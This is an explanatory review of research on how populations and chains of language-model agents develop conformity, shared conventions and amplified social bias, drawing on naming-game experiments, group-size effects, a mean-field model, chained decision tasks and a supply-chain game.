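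Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025), in *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"*, pointed out that this knowledge doesn't tell an agent which of several equally good names to choose. They asked models how many opponents each had, and every response assumed only one. If each pair kept the first name it agreed on, different pairs would keep different names and the population would never agree on one. They accept that contamination may be a serious problem in other games. In informal tests of the ultimatum game, where one player proposes a division of money and the other can reject it, most models cited the literature as the basis for their choices.

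Asking a model whether it knows a game shows what it can recall, but not what knowledge it used while playing. In Bose's experiment, gpt-oss-120B evidently knew what an Asch subject was supposed to do, because the label changed its answers. It had the same knowledge in the blind condition but never conformed there.

### How much doubt this casts on other results

Bose suggests that some of the conformity in earlier studies may have come from models doing what the experiment's name implied they should. This is most plausible for a famous task with an obvious answer, especially if the prompt mentions Asch or conformity. Such a study now needs a blind condition, in which the prompt doesn't name the experiment, before its result can count as evidence of social influence.

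The argument is weaker for hard questions. Rajasekaran and Vasileiou use an older distinction from psychology between *informational influence*, in which people treat others' answers as evidence, and *normative influence*, in which they go along with the group to fit in. Bose's line task leaves almost no room for informational influence, because the agent can see the correct answer. The questions in BenchForm leave much more room for it, because the models were often unsure of their answers.

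Results from other models fit this explanation. In Liu and colleagues' CogMir, GPT-4 followed simulated peers only when it could not know the answer. The newer models that Rajasekaran and Vasileiou tested resisted implausible words. These results support Bose's finding that models ignore an obviously wrong majority, but they don't test the effect of the label.

gpt-oss-120B is also vulnerable to misinformation in settings that don't copy a famous experiment. *Misinformation Propagation in Benign Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) tested it in groups of three. On a set of ethics questions, debates that ended in a vote scored 0.89 when no agent was misinformed and 0.73 when one was. The other two agents could have outvoted it, so some of the fall probably came from agents changing their answers. A misinformed agent can offer false reasons, which may be more persuasive than the bare answers of Asch's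 accomplices.

Price negotiations differ even more from Bose's tests. In the experiment by Takenami and colleagues, buyers paid more even when only the seller's prompt explained anchoring. Describing the tactic to buyers lowered the price, whereas naming the Asch experiment made gpt-oss-120B conform. Naming a bias can therefore help an agent resist it or encourage the agent to display it. The effect may depend on whether the prompt presents the bias as a threat or as the subject of the study.

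Bose, an independent researcher working alone, ran four of the five main experiments on one model, and no other team seems to have repeated the comparison between named and blind conditions. All the peers were scripted, so the results also don't show whether a label seen by one agent would affect the others in an unscripted conversation. To find out, an experimenter could name the experiment to one agent in a group and compare the other agents' answers with those from a group where no agent had seen the name.

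## Shared conventions and bias in populations of agents

The clearest evidence that interaction can create a bias comes from a game in which pairs of agents try to choose the same name. Copies of Meta's Llama 3.1 70B picked the letters Q and M about equally often before they had played, but all 40 populations of them settled on M, even though M was no better than Q and none of the agents followed a script. The bias would not have appeared without interaction, but it came partly from a tendency already present in each copy of the model, which favours M when its prompt contains certain records of earlier games.

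### How the naming game works

Luc Steels devised the *naming game* to test whether a language could organise itself without central rules. As *Detection of communities with Naming Game-based methods* recounts, Baronchelli and colleagues published a simpler version in 2006. Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025), in *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations*, adapted the game for language models, following earlier experiments with people. It repeats these steps:

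1. A program picks two agents at random from the population.
2. Each agent reads the rules, a list of names in random order and a record of its last five games, which gives both players' choices and the points.
3. Each agent picks a name without seeing the other's choice.
4. If the names match, both agents gain 100 points. If not, both lose 50.
5. Both agents add the game to their memories and drop the oldest one if they now have more than five.

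The prompt describes a game with one partner, "Player 2", and never mentions a population, so agents have a reason to match that partner but not to seek wider agreement. They exchange only names, so this is a very limited form of dialogue.

To see how agreement can spread, suppose that 55% of the agents in a large population choose M. Each agent then meets three partners and adopts the name that most of them used. The chance that at least two of the three used M is

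3 × 0.55² × 0.45 + 0.55³ ≈ 0.575

so M's share rises to about 57%. Repeating the calculation gives 61%, then 66%, then 74%, and after seven rounds M has 98%. This growth depends on remembering more than one game. If each agent simply copied its latest partner, mismatched agents would swap names and M's share would stay at 55%.

The initial lead can arise by chance. If 24 neutral agents each pick Q or M, the split has an 84% chance of being uneven. M should lead in about half of the uneven splits and Q in the other half, so one population's agreement on a name isn't evidence of collective bias.

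### Neutral agents in biased populations

Ashery and colleagues usually tested populations of 24 agents, all copies of one model. Populations of Llama 3, Llama 3.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet agreed on one of ten available letters within 15 rounds, while Llama 2 populations took longer. Llama 3 populations of up to 200 agents also reached agreement.

Some of the resulting preferences already appeared in single agents. When the list contained the whole alphabet, Llama 3 agents overwhelmingly chose A on their first turn, and their populations settled on A. Another test used only Q and M. Ashery and colleagues considered a model unbiased if its choices with an empty memory did not differ significantly from an even split, and all four models met this criterion. The table uses counts from Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli's preprint, *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*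 (2024).

| Model | First choices that were M | Populations that settled on M |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 48.7% | 40 of 40 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 50.8% | 40 of 40 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 50.2% | 26 of 40 |
| Llama 2 70B | 50.1% | 36 of 40 |

The published counts for Llama 2 add up to 9,100 choices instead of the stated 10,000. This is probably a misprint, because the reported test result fits 50.1%.

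The result for Claude is much weaker than the others. If both names were equally likely to win, a split at least as uneven as 26 to 14 would occur about 8% of the time. The evidence is even weaker for Llama 3 populations choosing between F and J, which settled on F in 24 of 40 runs. Forty runs are too few to establish a bias of that size, although Ashery and colleagues count both results as collective biases.

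A slight preference for M that the single-agent test missed is not a convincing explanation for the populations' choice of M. Counting votes can enlarge a small preference, but not by nearly enough here. If Llama 3.1's 50.8% were a real preference, a vote among 24 agents that never interacted would favour M only about 53% of the time. Repeated play might enlarge it further, since even a small fixed preference decides the outcome in the theoretical naming game. But Llama 3 leaned slightly towards Q before play, and all of its populations chose M.

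The effect also appeared with two other versions of the prompt and with random six-character strings instead of letters, so it doesn't depend on one wording or on familiar names.

### The source of the preference for M

Ashery and colleagues looked for the source of the bias in the first three games played by Llama 3.1 agents. After the first game, an agent nearly always repeated its name if it had matched and switched if it had not. These responses were almost symmetrical, and M made up 48.7% of choices in the second game. In the third game, its share was 56.3%.

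A neutral agent would respond in the same way if the two names were swapped throughout its memory, but Llama 3.1 did not. Each row of the table compares two histories that differ only by this swap, so "this name" is M in one column and Q in the other.

| The agent's first two games | Then chooses this name, if M | Then chooses this name, if Q |
|---|---|---|
| Two mismatches, having played the other name and then this one | 54.9% | 15.2% |
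| A mismatch after playing the other name, then a match on this one | 100.0% | 99.6% |
| A match on the other name, then a mismatch with a partner who played this one | 93.6% | 84.1% |
| Two matches on this name | 99.9% | 98.9% |

All four rows favour M, and the first accounts for nearly four fifths of the total difference. In a population of 24 agents, about three would have each of the eight histories, and on average 13.5 would choose M in the third game.

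With M at 56.3%, two agents paired at random both choose M about 32% of the time and both choose Q about 19% of the time. Matches on M therefore outnumber matches on Q by about five to three, and agents tend to keep a name that has just earned them points.

So Llama 3.1 is neutral only when its memory is empty. An experimenter could find its preference for M without any other agents by putting the histories from the table in the prompt. Interaction still matters, because agents that never saw a partner's choice would have no such histories and would keep choosing each name about half the time. Whether the bias counts as emergent therefore depends on whether the single-agent baseline includes prompts with these histories.

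Ashery and colleagues also tested the version of Llama 3.1 without instruction training, using a pair of random strings. It chose one string 50.6% of the time with an empty memory and 63.0% after one game. This suggests that instruction training isn't necessary for the asymmetry. But the model showed little sign of playing the game. After a match on the less favoured string, it repeated that string only 47% of the time. The test also covered only the first three games and did not include a population.

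### Committed minorities

Once a population agrees on a name, a few agents that never use it may be able to change the convention. Ashery and colleagues started populations with memories that contained only Q or only M, then replaced some agents with *committed* agents, which were scripted to always use the other name. The rest remained free to choose. The table shows the smallest number of committed agents that changed the convention.

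| Model | Population | To replace M with Q | To replace Q with M |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 48 | 6 (12.5%) | 1 (2%) |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 24 | 10 (42%) | 0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 24 | 5 (21%) | 5 (21%) |
| Llama 2 70B | 24 | 16 (67%) | 11 (46%) |

Llama 3.1 populations abandoned Q without any committed agents. In Llama 2 populations, replacing M took a committed majority, so "committed minority" is the wrong term. Claude populations needed the same number of committed agents to replace either convention, which fits Claude's weak preference for M in the earlier test.

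Five committed agents among 24 were enough to make populations of Claude agents give up an established name. Each of the other agents met a committed one in about 22% of its games, or roughly one of its last five. Ashery and colleagues compare these figures with an experiment in which about 25% of a human group could overturn a convention.

The thresholds are approximate. For most models, the researchers allowed 30 rounds for the change, so a smaller minority might have succeeded with more time. They ran each test ten times, but with Llama 3 they ran each test three times and used a memory of three games instead of five, so its low thresholds are not directly comparable with the others.

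### Amplified, created and reversed preferences

A follow-up by largely the same team, *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (Flint, Aiello and colleagues, 2026), tested whether interaction could also strengthen or reverse an existing preference. It used GPT-4o, Microsoft's Phi-4, Alibaba's QwQ-32B and Llama 3.1 70B, all of which were more than a year old when the paper appeared. The agents chose between the two words in one of 11 pairs, such as "man" and "woman", that earlier work had linked to social bias.

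Running a model for every choice would have made large populations too expensive. The researchers instead asked each model once about every possible memory and stored the probability of each word. Two words and a memory of up to five games give 1 + 4 + 16 + 64 + 256 + 1,024 = 1,365 possible memories. The probabilities come from the scores that the model assigns to possible next words:

chance of word A = e^(a/T) ÷ (e^(a/T) + e^(b/T))

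Here a and b are the scores of words A and B, e is the constant 2.718…, and T is the temperature, which was 0.5. If A's score is 0.1 higher than B's, the chance of A is about 55%.

The probability that an agent chooses a given word when its memory is empty measures its *individual bias*. Flint and colleagues called an agent neutral if this probability was less than one percentage point from 50%. They measured collective bias as the share of 1,000 simulated populations that settled on each word.

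*Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (2025), a preprint by Flint, Aiello and colleagues, compares the simulations with models that wrote out their answers. For one pair of words and a shorter memory, the probabilities differed significantly for 4 of 64 memories, about as many as would be expected by chance. The group outcomes also matched closely in the three cases the researchers checked.

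In populations of 24 GPT-4o or Llama agents, interaction changed individual preferences in three ways:

- For "American" and "Mexican", agents already preferred "Mexican", and the populations chose it more consistently.
- For "White" and "African", the agents were neutral, but the populations favoured "African".
- For "straight" and "gay", agents preferred "straight", but the populations favoured "gay".

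The theoretical naming game reproduces only the first of these effects. Its agents keep a list of words and have a fixed preference between them. The language models' preferences changed with their memories, so a population could develop a bias its members did not have at the start, or reverse one they did have.

The direction of the bias also depended on the model. QwQ and Phi-4 populations settled on "her", and GPT-4o and Llama populations on "his". Yet single agents of all four models had nearly the same initial preferences. Llama populations almost always chose the same word of a pair, whereas GPT-4o populations of this size had only mild biases.

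In both papers, the agents had to give a word before a reason. This prevented an explanation from influencing the choice, but even QwQ, a reasoning model, therefore chose without reasoning first. The results may not hold for agents that deliberate.

Flint and colleagues also had agents give each other short explanations for their choices. Populations of neutral agents still became biased, and the bias still grew with group size. This makes the finding more relevant to ordinary dialogue, but they have not yet shown whether reversal also occurs there.

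### The effect of group size

Larger populations had more predictable outcomes. For the words "White" and "African", GPT-4o populations settled on "African" in the following shares of runs:

| Agents | Runs that settled on "African" |
|---|---|
| 3 | 59.9% |
| 10 | 72.0% |
| 100 | 98.1% |
| 1,000 | 100%, after rounding |

Going from 10 to 100 agents added 26 percentage points, but adding another 900 could add only two more, so the increase is not proportional to the number of agents. Counting votes can't explain the result, because if the agents had an undetected preference of 0.7 points for "African", a vote among 100 of them would choose it only about 56% of the time.

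Chance has more influence in small groups. When agents have no initial preference between two words, the share that first chooses a given word typically differs from 50% by about 16 percentage points in a group of 10, five points in a group of 100 and less than two points in a group of 1,000. An early lead for "White" can therefore spread through a small group before the agents' responses to their memories have much effect, whereas in a large group those responses determine the outcome.

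Flint and colleagues define a critical population size, N_c, above which every run that reaches agreement ends on the same word. N_c ranged from two agents for Llama choosing between "short" and "tall" to about 10,000 for QwQ choosing between "Black" and "White". Rare exceptions above N_c are still possible because they might not appear in 1,000 runs.

Testing only one group size could miss the bias or even get its direction wrong. Llama agents individually preferred "straight" to "gay", and this preference reversed only in populations of six or more.

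Neither word in these pairs is correct, so greater predictability does not mean greater accuracy. NTT Research's *Can Adding More AI Agents Reduce Performance?* describes a game with a correct answer, in which each agent sees one part of a hidden flag and the group tries to identify the country. Average accuracy was highest with 16 agents and fell in larger groups. Extra agents can add evidence for the right country, but they can also add support for a wrong one.

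### The mean-field model

To explain why large populations become predictable, Flint and colleagues used a *mean-field* model. This treats the population as infinitely large and tracks the share of agents with each possible memory, ignoring random differences between individuals. The equation is

dx_k/dt = −x_k + Σ_i Σ_j x_i x_j P_k(i, j)

- x_k is the share of agents that have memory k, and dx_k/dt is the rate at which this share changes.
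- t is time, measured so that each agent plays one game per unit on average.
- x_i and x_j are the shares of agents with memories i and j, so x_i x_j is the chance that an agent with memory i meets a partner with memory j.
- P_k(i, j) is the chance that the agent with memory i has memory k after that game.
- Each Σ means adding over all possible memories.

The term −x_k accounts for agents with memory k that play a game and update their memories. The sum accounts for all agents whose games leave them with memory k.

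The stored probabilities determine P_k. Suppose the agent chooses word A with probability 0.9 and its partner chooses it with probability 0.3. Then both choose A with probability 0.27, only the agent does with probability 0.63, only the partner does with probability 0.03, and neither does with probability 0.07. Each outcome adds a different game to the agent's memory. P_k(i, j) is the probability of the outcome that produces memory k, or zero if no outcome does.

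A *fixed point* is a state in which none of the shares changes. Agreement on A is a fixed point if all memories contain only A and agents with that memory always choose A. To test whether it is stable, the researchers calculated how quickly a small disturbance would grow or shrink. The disturbance eventually changes in proportion to e^(λt), where λ is the largest eigenvalue of the equations near the fixed point, so it shrinks if λ is negative and grows if λ is positive.

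The preprint gives these values of λ for "White" and "African":

| Model | Agreement on "White" | Agreement on "African" |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | −0.616 | −0.918 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.433 | −0.453 |

For Llama, agreement on "White" is unstable. A small departure from it would double about every 1.6 games per agent, so the population would eventually move to "African". This resembles what happened in the Llama 3.1 populations that abandoned Q without a committed minority.

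For GPT-4o, agreement on "African" and agreement on "White" are both stable. A large population that had already agreed on "White" would return to it after a small disturbance. But a large population that starts with empty memories always settles on "African", because empty memories lie in that agreement's *basin of attraction*, the set of starting conditions that lead to it. Chance can push a small population into the basin of "White", but this becomes less likely as the population grows.

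The equation doesn't contain the population size, so it cannot give N_c directly. It predicts the outcome for an infinite population, and N_c is the size at which the simulations begin to match that prediction every time.

The model can also explain why some populations never agree. When Llama agents choose between "less" and "more", agreement on either word is unstable, and large populations continue to use both.

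### Can tests of one agent predict the group?

Flint and colleagues predicted group outcomes from probabilities they obtained from one model at a time, without any live interaction. Testing only the first choice misses the bias, but testing all 1,365 memories and then running a simulation can reveal it. The university's press release by Quadir says that a model that is aligned when tested alone can still produce outcomes nobody chose when copies of it interact. The study suggests that the release is wrong to add that "no amount of single-agent evaluation will reveal it".

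This approach would be much harder outside such a simple game. With ten names instead of two, each game has 100 possible outcomes, so there are ten billion possible records of five games. Conversations in ordinary language have far more possible histories. Testing real groups may then be the only practical option, even if the individual agents' responses could in principle predict the result.

### Is collective bias a cognitive bias?

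Flint and colleagues use "misalignment" for a mismatch between what agents prefer individually and what their population chooses. They state that this mismatch does not directly correspond to a departure from human values. An agent that chooses "gay" rather than "straight" in this game isn't expressing a view about people, because the prompt gives the words no context. An outcome also isn't worse just because it reverses the agents' individual preference.

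An individual agent that favours one name also probably isn't making a mistake, because a shared preference helps agents coordinate, even if it has no other justification. If every agent chooses M half the time, two agents match in 50% of games and earn an average of 25 points each per game. If every agent chooses M 90% of the time, they match in 82% of games and earn an average of 73 points each.

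Copying a partner after a mismatch fits the broad definition of conformity, but the rules of this game reward matching. The game therefore doesn't show that an agent would abandon a correct answer to agree with others, as some people did in the Asch experiments.

The best argument for calling this a cognitive bias is that the agents treat equivalent histories differently. If the names have no meaning and the rewards are the same, swapping Q and M throughout the prompt should swap the probabilities of choosing them. Llama 3.1 fails this test, much as people do when they show the framing effect. An equal chance of settling on either name is a clear statistical standard for the population, but it doesn't define correct judgement the way a known answer to a question does.

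Such a bias could cause harm if the options had unequal consequences that the agents did not consider. For example, if agents had to agree on one of two equally qualified suppliers, a consistent preference for one would be unfair to the other, even if every agent seemed neutral when asked alone. Neither study tested such a decision.

### Mixed models and networks

All agents in each population were copies of one model, and any two could interact. Both groups of researchers suggest testing mixed populations and more realistic networks next.

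Mixing language models in one population could change the outcome considerably. GPT-4o populations settle on "his" and QwQ populations on "her", but these results don't show what a half-and-half population would do. The model whose agents switch words less readily might prevail even with fewer agents, as some committed minorities did. Researchers could extend the mean-field model to track the memories of each language model's agents separately, then vary the proportions to find where the preferred word changes.

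A network limits which agents can meet. Tightly connected groups may settle on different words and keep them for a long time, which is why a version of the naming game can help detect communities. If 100 GPT-4o agents choosing between "White" and "African" were split into ten separate groups of ten, each group would have a 72% chance of settling on "African", but all ten would do so in only about 4% of runs. If all 100 agents could meet, the population would settle on "African" in about 98% of runs. The number of agents that interact closely may matter more than the total number in the system.

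## Bias passed along chains of agents

When agents work in a chain, each one reads the output of the agent before it and passes on its own. In *Aligned Agents, Biased Swarm*, Li, Gao and Wang tested chains of four agents that had to choose between people of different ages, genders and races. With seven of the eight models, the last agent favoured one person more strongly than the first did. This is good evidence that chains can strengthen a preference, but weaker evidence of growing bias, because the prompts told the agents to consider age, race and gender, and some of the preferences had reasonable grounds.

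### How a chain can strengthen a slight preference

Agents in a discussion can object to one another and revise their earlier answers, but the first agent in a one-way chain never receives a reply. Its answer becomes part of the next agent's input and gains support if that agent builds on it instead of questioning it.

Suppose four agents take turns assigning probabilities to options A, B and C, and each would answer 40%, 30% and 30% alone. The second agent treats the first agent's answer as separate evidence and multiplies those probabilities by its own. The results are in the ratio 16 to 9 to 9, which puts A at 47%. If each later agent does the same with the answer just before its own, the third puts A at 54% and the fourth at 61%. Multiplying would be reasonable if each agent had its own evidence for A, but copies of one model reading the same question don't, so they count one slight preference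 four times.

### Choosing between three people

Li and colleagues adapted Discrim-Eval, a set of yes-or-no questions by the AI company Anthropic about decisions such as whether a patient should receive a kidney. Most models answer yes whoever the patient is, which leaves little difference between patients to measure, so the researchers turned 70 of the scenarios into choices between three people who differed in age, gender and race. Each agent gave every person a probability and explained its answer.

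In the simplest chain, four identical agents answered in turn, and each read the reasons given by all the agents before it. The parallel and fully connected layouts had six agents in four layers. A judging agent answered first, with a prompt that described it as fair and unbiased. Four persona agents (a doctor, an engineer, a lawyer and a merchant) answered next, and a summarising agent gave the final answer. The fully connected layout had more links between the layers than the parallel one.

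The main measure was the *Gini coefficient*, which economists use for inequality of income. For three probabilities, the worked examples in the paper reduce to

Gini = ⅔ × (largest probability − smallest probability)

If an agent answers 60%, 20% and 20%, the coefficient is ⅔ × 0.4, or about 0.27. An even split scores 0, and complete certainty about one person scores 0.67. The paper also contains a formula with a different divisor and a maximum of 1, but if the agents mostly answered in multiples of 10%, only the version above fits the published averages.

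One published chain of DeepSeek-R1 agents considered three freelance writers whose accounts a website might suspend:

| Agent | 50-year-old | 80-year-old | 100-year-old | Gini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 30% | 50% | 0.20 |
| 2 | 10% | 30% | 60% | 0.33 |
| 3 | 10% | 20% | 70% | 0.40 |
| 4 | 10% | 20% | 70% | 0.40 |

The later agents gave the first agent's reasons again, often in the same words. They added little evidence but became more confident.

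The next table gives the average coefficient of the first and last agents over all 70 scenarios.

| Model | Chain of identical agents | Parallel | Fully connected |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.133 → 0.186 | 0.128 → 0.191 | 0.121 → 0.184 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.270 → 0.384 | 0.278 → 0.284 | 0.259 → 0.279 |
| Step-1-flash | 0.070 → 0.085 | 0.065 → 0.105 | 0.067 → 0.109 |
| GPT-4o | 0.077 → 0.109 | 0.074 → 0.146 | 0.065 → 0.140 |
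| GPT-4o mini | 0.099 → 0.163 | 0.087 → 0.158 | 0.086 → 0.171 |
| GLM-4v-flash | 0.151 → 0.194 | 0.153 → 0.278 | 0.151 → 0.297 |
| Qwen-Max | 0.140 → 0.212 | 0.134 → 0.190 | 0.138 → 0.191 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.149 → 0.119 | 0.093 → 0.141 | 0.092 → 0.131 |

Only the simple chain of Gemini agents became more even. Li and colleagues conclude that the fully connected layout often strengthens preferences most, but its final average (0.188) was almost the same as the parallel layout's (0.187).

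Growth in bias along a chain is usually expressed as the last agent's coefficient divided by the first agent's, which can make a small preference look alarming. In the fully connected layout, GPT-4o's coefficient more than doubled while DeepSeek-R1's rose by only 8%, but DeepSeek-R1's final answers were twice as uneven as GPT-4o's.

The increase was not steady from one agent to the next. In the parallel layout, the DeepSeek-R1 lawyer agent had a coefficient of 0.160, well below the judging agent's 0.278. In another chain, a DeepSeek-V3 agent told to evaluate the earlier analyses lowered the coefficient from 0.147 to 0.091, but the summarising agent after it raised it back to 0.148. A later agent can therefore weaken a preference, depending on its role, but the next agent may restore it.

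When Li and colleagues linked four fully connected units in a row, the first unit accounted for 51% to 73% of the total increase in extremity, depending on the model. Longer systems therefore didn't become extreme without limit.

### Were the agents aligned, and were their preferences biased?

Li and colleagues call models "aligned" if developers have trained them to avoid bias and they look roughly neutral on simple tests. On the yes-or-no version of the task, when the questions did not state the demographic details, they found bias in 10% of DeepSeek-V3's answers and 11% of GPT-4o's. But on the three-person task, even the first agents favored one of the three people. The chains therefore amplified an existing preference, and there is little evidence that one emerged from neutral agents.

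Some of the first agents' apparent bias may come from rounding. The most even answer possible in multiples of 10% is 40%, 30% and 30%, which scores 0.067. GPT-4o's first agent averaged only slightly more.

An even split also wasn't always the right answer. In a scenario about a kidney transplant, a chain of Qwen-Max agents raised the youngest patient's share from 80% to 90% because a younger patient would probably benefit for longer. In one about a job, GPT-4o agents favoured the only candidate who had helped launch a diversity programme. In the scenario with the three writers, it isn't clear whether "prioritising" someone meant suspending their account or sparing it.

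The Gini coefficient also doesn't show which person is ahead. Flint and colleagues found that interaction can reverse a preference, but the coefficient would stay the same if the new preference were as strong as the old one. Li and colleagues counted the final choices of a DeepSeek-V3 chain and found that it favoured younger people, women and Black people. They don't report the same count for the first agent, so the chain may only have passed on a preference that the first agent already had.

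A better test would rotate the names, ages and genders among otherwise identical descriptions, so that any consistent preference would have to come from those details. It would also have a single agent revise its own answer three times, to show how much of the growth in bias comes simply from reconsidering.

These experiments concern social bias, which is unequal treatment of people because of characteristics such as age or race, so they are not evidence about the gambler's fallacy. The first agent's probabilities may have anchored the later agents, but testing that would require scripting a high and a low first answer to the same question.

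In a scenario about work visas, Li and colleagues also added one sentence saying that young people are often responsible for innovative achievements. Without it, a Gemini model gave the three applicants 40%, 30% and 30%. With it, the first agent gave the youngest applicant 60%, and the other three agents gave 70%. Most of the change happened before any agent received another's answer. The agents also wrote that they were following the prompt, which had told them to consider both age and the added sentence.

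### When other agents reduce a bias

*The Social Cost of Intelligence* found that more communication between agents increased social bias, but that a chain was the safest layout. Groups of five agents answered questions where the correct option was that the answer was unknown and the other options expressed stereotypes. A group succeeded only if every agent finished without choosing a stereotype. With GPT-4o mini, 86.9% of chains succeeded, compared with 81.8% of groups in which all agents could read one another. For Llama 3.1 70B, the figures were 83.9% and 70.7%.

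Neighbours in this chain could apparently write to each other, since it had eight links, 40% of the 20 possible one-way links between five agents. The agents also answered independently before they communicated, whereas the later agents in Li and colleagues' study read earlier answers first. The two studies therefore don't contradict each other.

In another experiment, groups of four GPT-4.1 mini agents represented the social groups that the questions were about. A single agent avoided stereotypes 86.4% of the time. The success rate was 84.3% for groups told to cooperate, 77.6% for those told to debate and 26.7% for those told to compete. But a group has four chances to fail, so if its agents never talked and made independent errors, all four would avoid stereotypes only about 56% of the time (0.864⁴). Agents that tend to make the same errors would do better, so the cooperating and debating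 groups' lower scores relative to a single agent don't establish that talking did harm. The competing groups fell well below 56%, although the instruction to compete may have changed the agents' answers even before they communicated.

A system can also reduce bias by including information from outside the language models. Wu and colleagues, who planted a preference for male or female students in agents predicting exam failure, compared three systems:

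- A lone prediction agent estimated each student's risk of failing.
- In a two-agent system, an explanation agent first summarised patterns in the data for the prediction agent.
- The full system added a conventional statistical predictor and a judging agent. If the language model and the predictor agreed on whether a student would fail, the system used the predictor's probability. If they disagreed, the judging agent decided.

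The table gives the bias towards female students in mathematics, measured as the shift from a run without the instruction.

| Model | Lone agent | Two agents, prediction agent instructed | Full system, prediction agent instructed | Full system, all agents instructed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.088 | 0.165 | 0.030 | 0.103 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.171 | 0.076 | 0.053 | 0.090 |
| Gemini 3 | 0.387 | 0.476 | 0.077 | 0.366 |
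| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.290 | 0.125 | 0.065 | 0.083 |
| Qwen3.6 Plus | 0.296 | 0.183 | 0.044 | 0.143 |

When only the prediction agent had the biased instruction, the full system had 74% less bias on average than the two-agent system. Whenever a separate predictor agreed with the language model, the system discarded the language model's probability. The predictor had never received the instruction, so this step reduced the bias without the agents correcting each other through discussion.

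The bias increased again when all the agents had the instruction, because the judging agent then applied the same preference when settling disagreements. Wu and colleagues emphasise that the combined effect could exceed the sum of the separate ones. For Gemini 3, the effects of instructing each agent separately add up to 0.188, about half the combined effect of 0.366. But for Claude, DeepSeek and Qwen, the combined effect was smaller than the sum. Even when every agent had the instruction, the full system was less biased than the lone agent for four of the five models.

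These results suggest that a system is more likely to reduce a bias when something that doesn't share the bias can influence the decision. Li and colleagues' chains had no such outside source. The agents all read the same question, and their prompts directed them to the same characteristics.

### A story passed through 15 agents

The CogMir framework also includes a version of the telephone game, in which people pass a message along a line and compare the result with the original. Liu and colleagues had 15 agents pass on ten short stories, ten times each, telling them to paraphrase and not copy. They measured how often the meaning had changed.

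| Judge of the change | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Language models | 37.4% | 0.07% |
| Software that measures similarity of meaning | 75.8% | 0% |
| People | 45.5% | 9.5% |

GPT-3.5 distorted the stories far more than GPT-4 by every measure, but the rates varied greatly depending on who or what judged the stories. People found changes in GPT-4's stories that the software missed. Both models are now very old, so the percentages are a poor guide to current models.

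Human rumours tend to become shorter as people pass them on, but the agents' messages grew. Liu and colleagues report a "contraction rate" of −97% for GPT-3.5 and −92% for GPT-4. If this is a percentage of the original length, the messages nearly doubled. One likely reason is that people forget details, while each agent received the whole previous message and had to reword it.

*The PIMMUR Principles* (2025), an audit of 576 social simulations, criticises chains in which agents are only asked to paraphrase, because human retelling depends on memory and interpretation. When the auditors reran five experiments under stricter conditions, published patterns often disappeared or reversed, including the decay of messages in a telephone game.

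Small error rates can add up over a long chain. If each of 14 handovers has a 4% chance of changing an important fact, and no later agent restores it, the fact will be wrong in about 44% of final messages (1 − 0.96¹⁴). *LLM as a Broken Telephone* (2025), which mainly used chains of translations, found that longer chains distorted texts more. *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game* (2024) tracked properties such as positivity and toxicity and found that texts could drift towards particular states, which it calls attractors.

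Distortion counts as bias only if it has a consistent direction, and CogMir's measures don't test for one. *Faithful, Not Corrective* (2026) reports that most studies of chains of agents use translations or social content instead of facts that a program can check.

### Orders passed along a supply chain

Agents can also affect one another through numbers alone. *Dynamics of Cognitive Heterogeneity* (Jiang, Hong and colleagues, 2026) used the *Beer Distribution Game*, a standard supply-chain simulation. A retailer orders from a wholesaler, the wholesaler from a distributor, and the distributor from a manufacturer. Deliveries take time, and each agent pays for both unsold stock and unfilled orders. Customers wanted between zero and eight units in each of 20 periods, but only the retailer saw this demand directly.

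When people or agents manage a supply chain, small changes in demand tend to cause larger and larger swings in orders further up the chain. This is called the *bullwhip effect*. Jiang and colleagues found it in teams of DeepSeek-V3, DeepSeek-R1, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 agents playing a supply-chain game. The game doesn't make the effect inevitable, because a simple rule based on recent demand did not produce a significant bullwhip effect.

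They attribute the effect to two human-like biases, myopia and self-interest. Myopia here means giving too little weight to goods already on their way. Suppose an agent wants 20 units in total and has eight in stock and eight in transit. It should order four, but if it ignores the goods in transit, it will order 12. Its supplier then receives an order three times as large as necessary. In a statistical analysis of the orders, every type of team gave goods in transit less weight than goods in stock.

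Self-interest means lowering one's own costs at the expense of the whole chain. It is less convincing as a bias, because each agent's prompt told it to minimise costs and, when agents did not share information, to use only local information. An agent that follows those instructions may harm the others without favouring its own interests.

Without shared information, replacing one weaker agent with a stronger one could make the system worse. A stronger wholesaler, distributor or manufacturer reduced its own costs but increased the supply chain's total costs and the swings in orders. Jiang and colleagues suggest that a better reasoner responds more strongly to misleading local information. The retailer was an exception, perhaps because it saw real customer demand instead of another agent's orders. Myopia alone can't explain the pattern, since teams of only stronger agents were also myopic but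 had smaller swings.

With information sharing, every agent could see the stock and unfilled orders at all four stages. The table shows the effect on teams of identical agents. Order variance measures the size of the swings.

| Model | Median order variance, not shared → shared | Total cost, not shared → shared |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 18.7 → 11.1 | 751 → 585 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 12.3 → 9.5 | 487 → 407 |
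| GPT-4.1 | 23.1 → 20.7 | 642 → 586 |
| GPT-5 | 13.9 → 11.9 | 567 → 412 |

Costs fell by 9% to 27%. Replacing all four weaker agents with stronger ones reduced costs even more than having the weaker agents share information, especially for DeepSeek. The danger therefore came from improving only one agent, not from capable agents in general.

Jiang and colleagues conclude that sharing corrects both biases, but they also found that agents still gave too little weight to goods in transit. Sharing seems to have limited the damage from this mistake without eliminating the mistake itself. Unlike the other prompt, the sharing prompt also asked agents to make "globally optimal decisions", so some of the improvement may have come from this new goal. Testing the shared information and the request separately would show how much each contributed.
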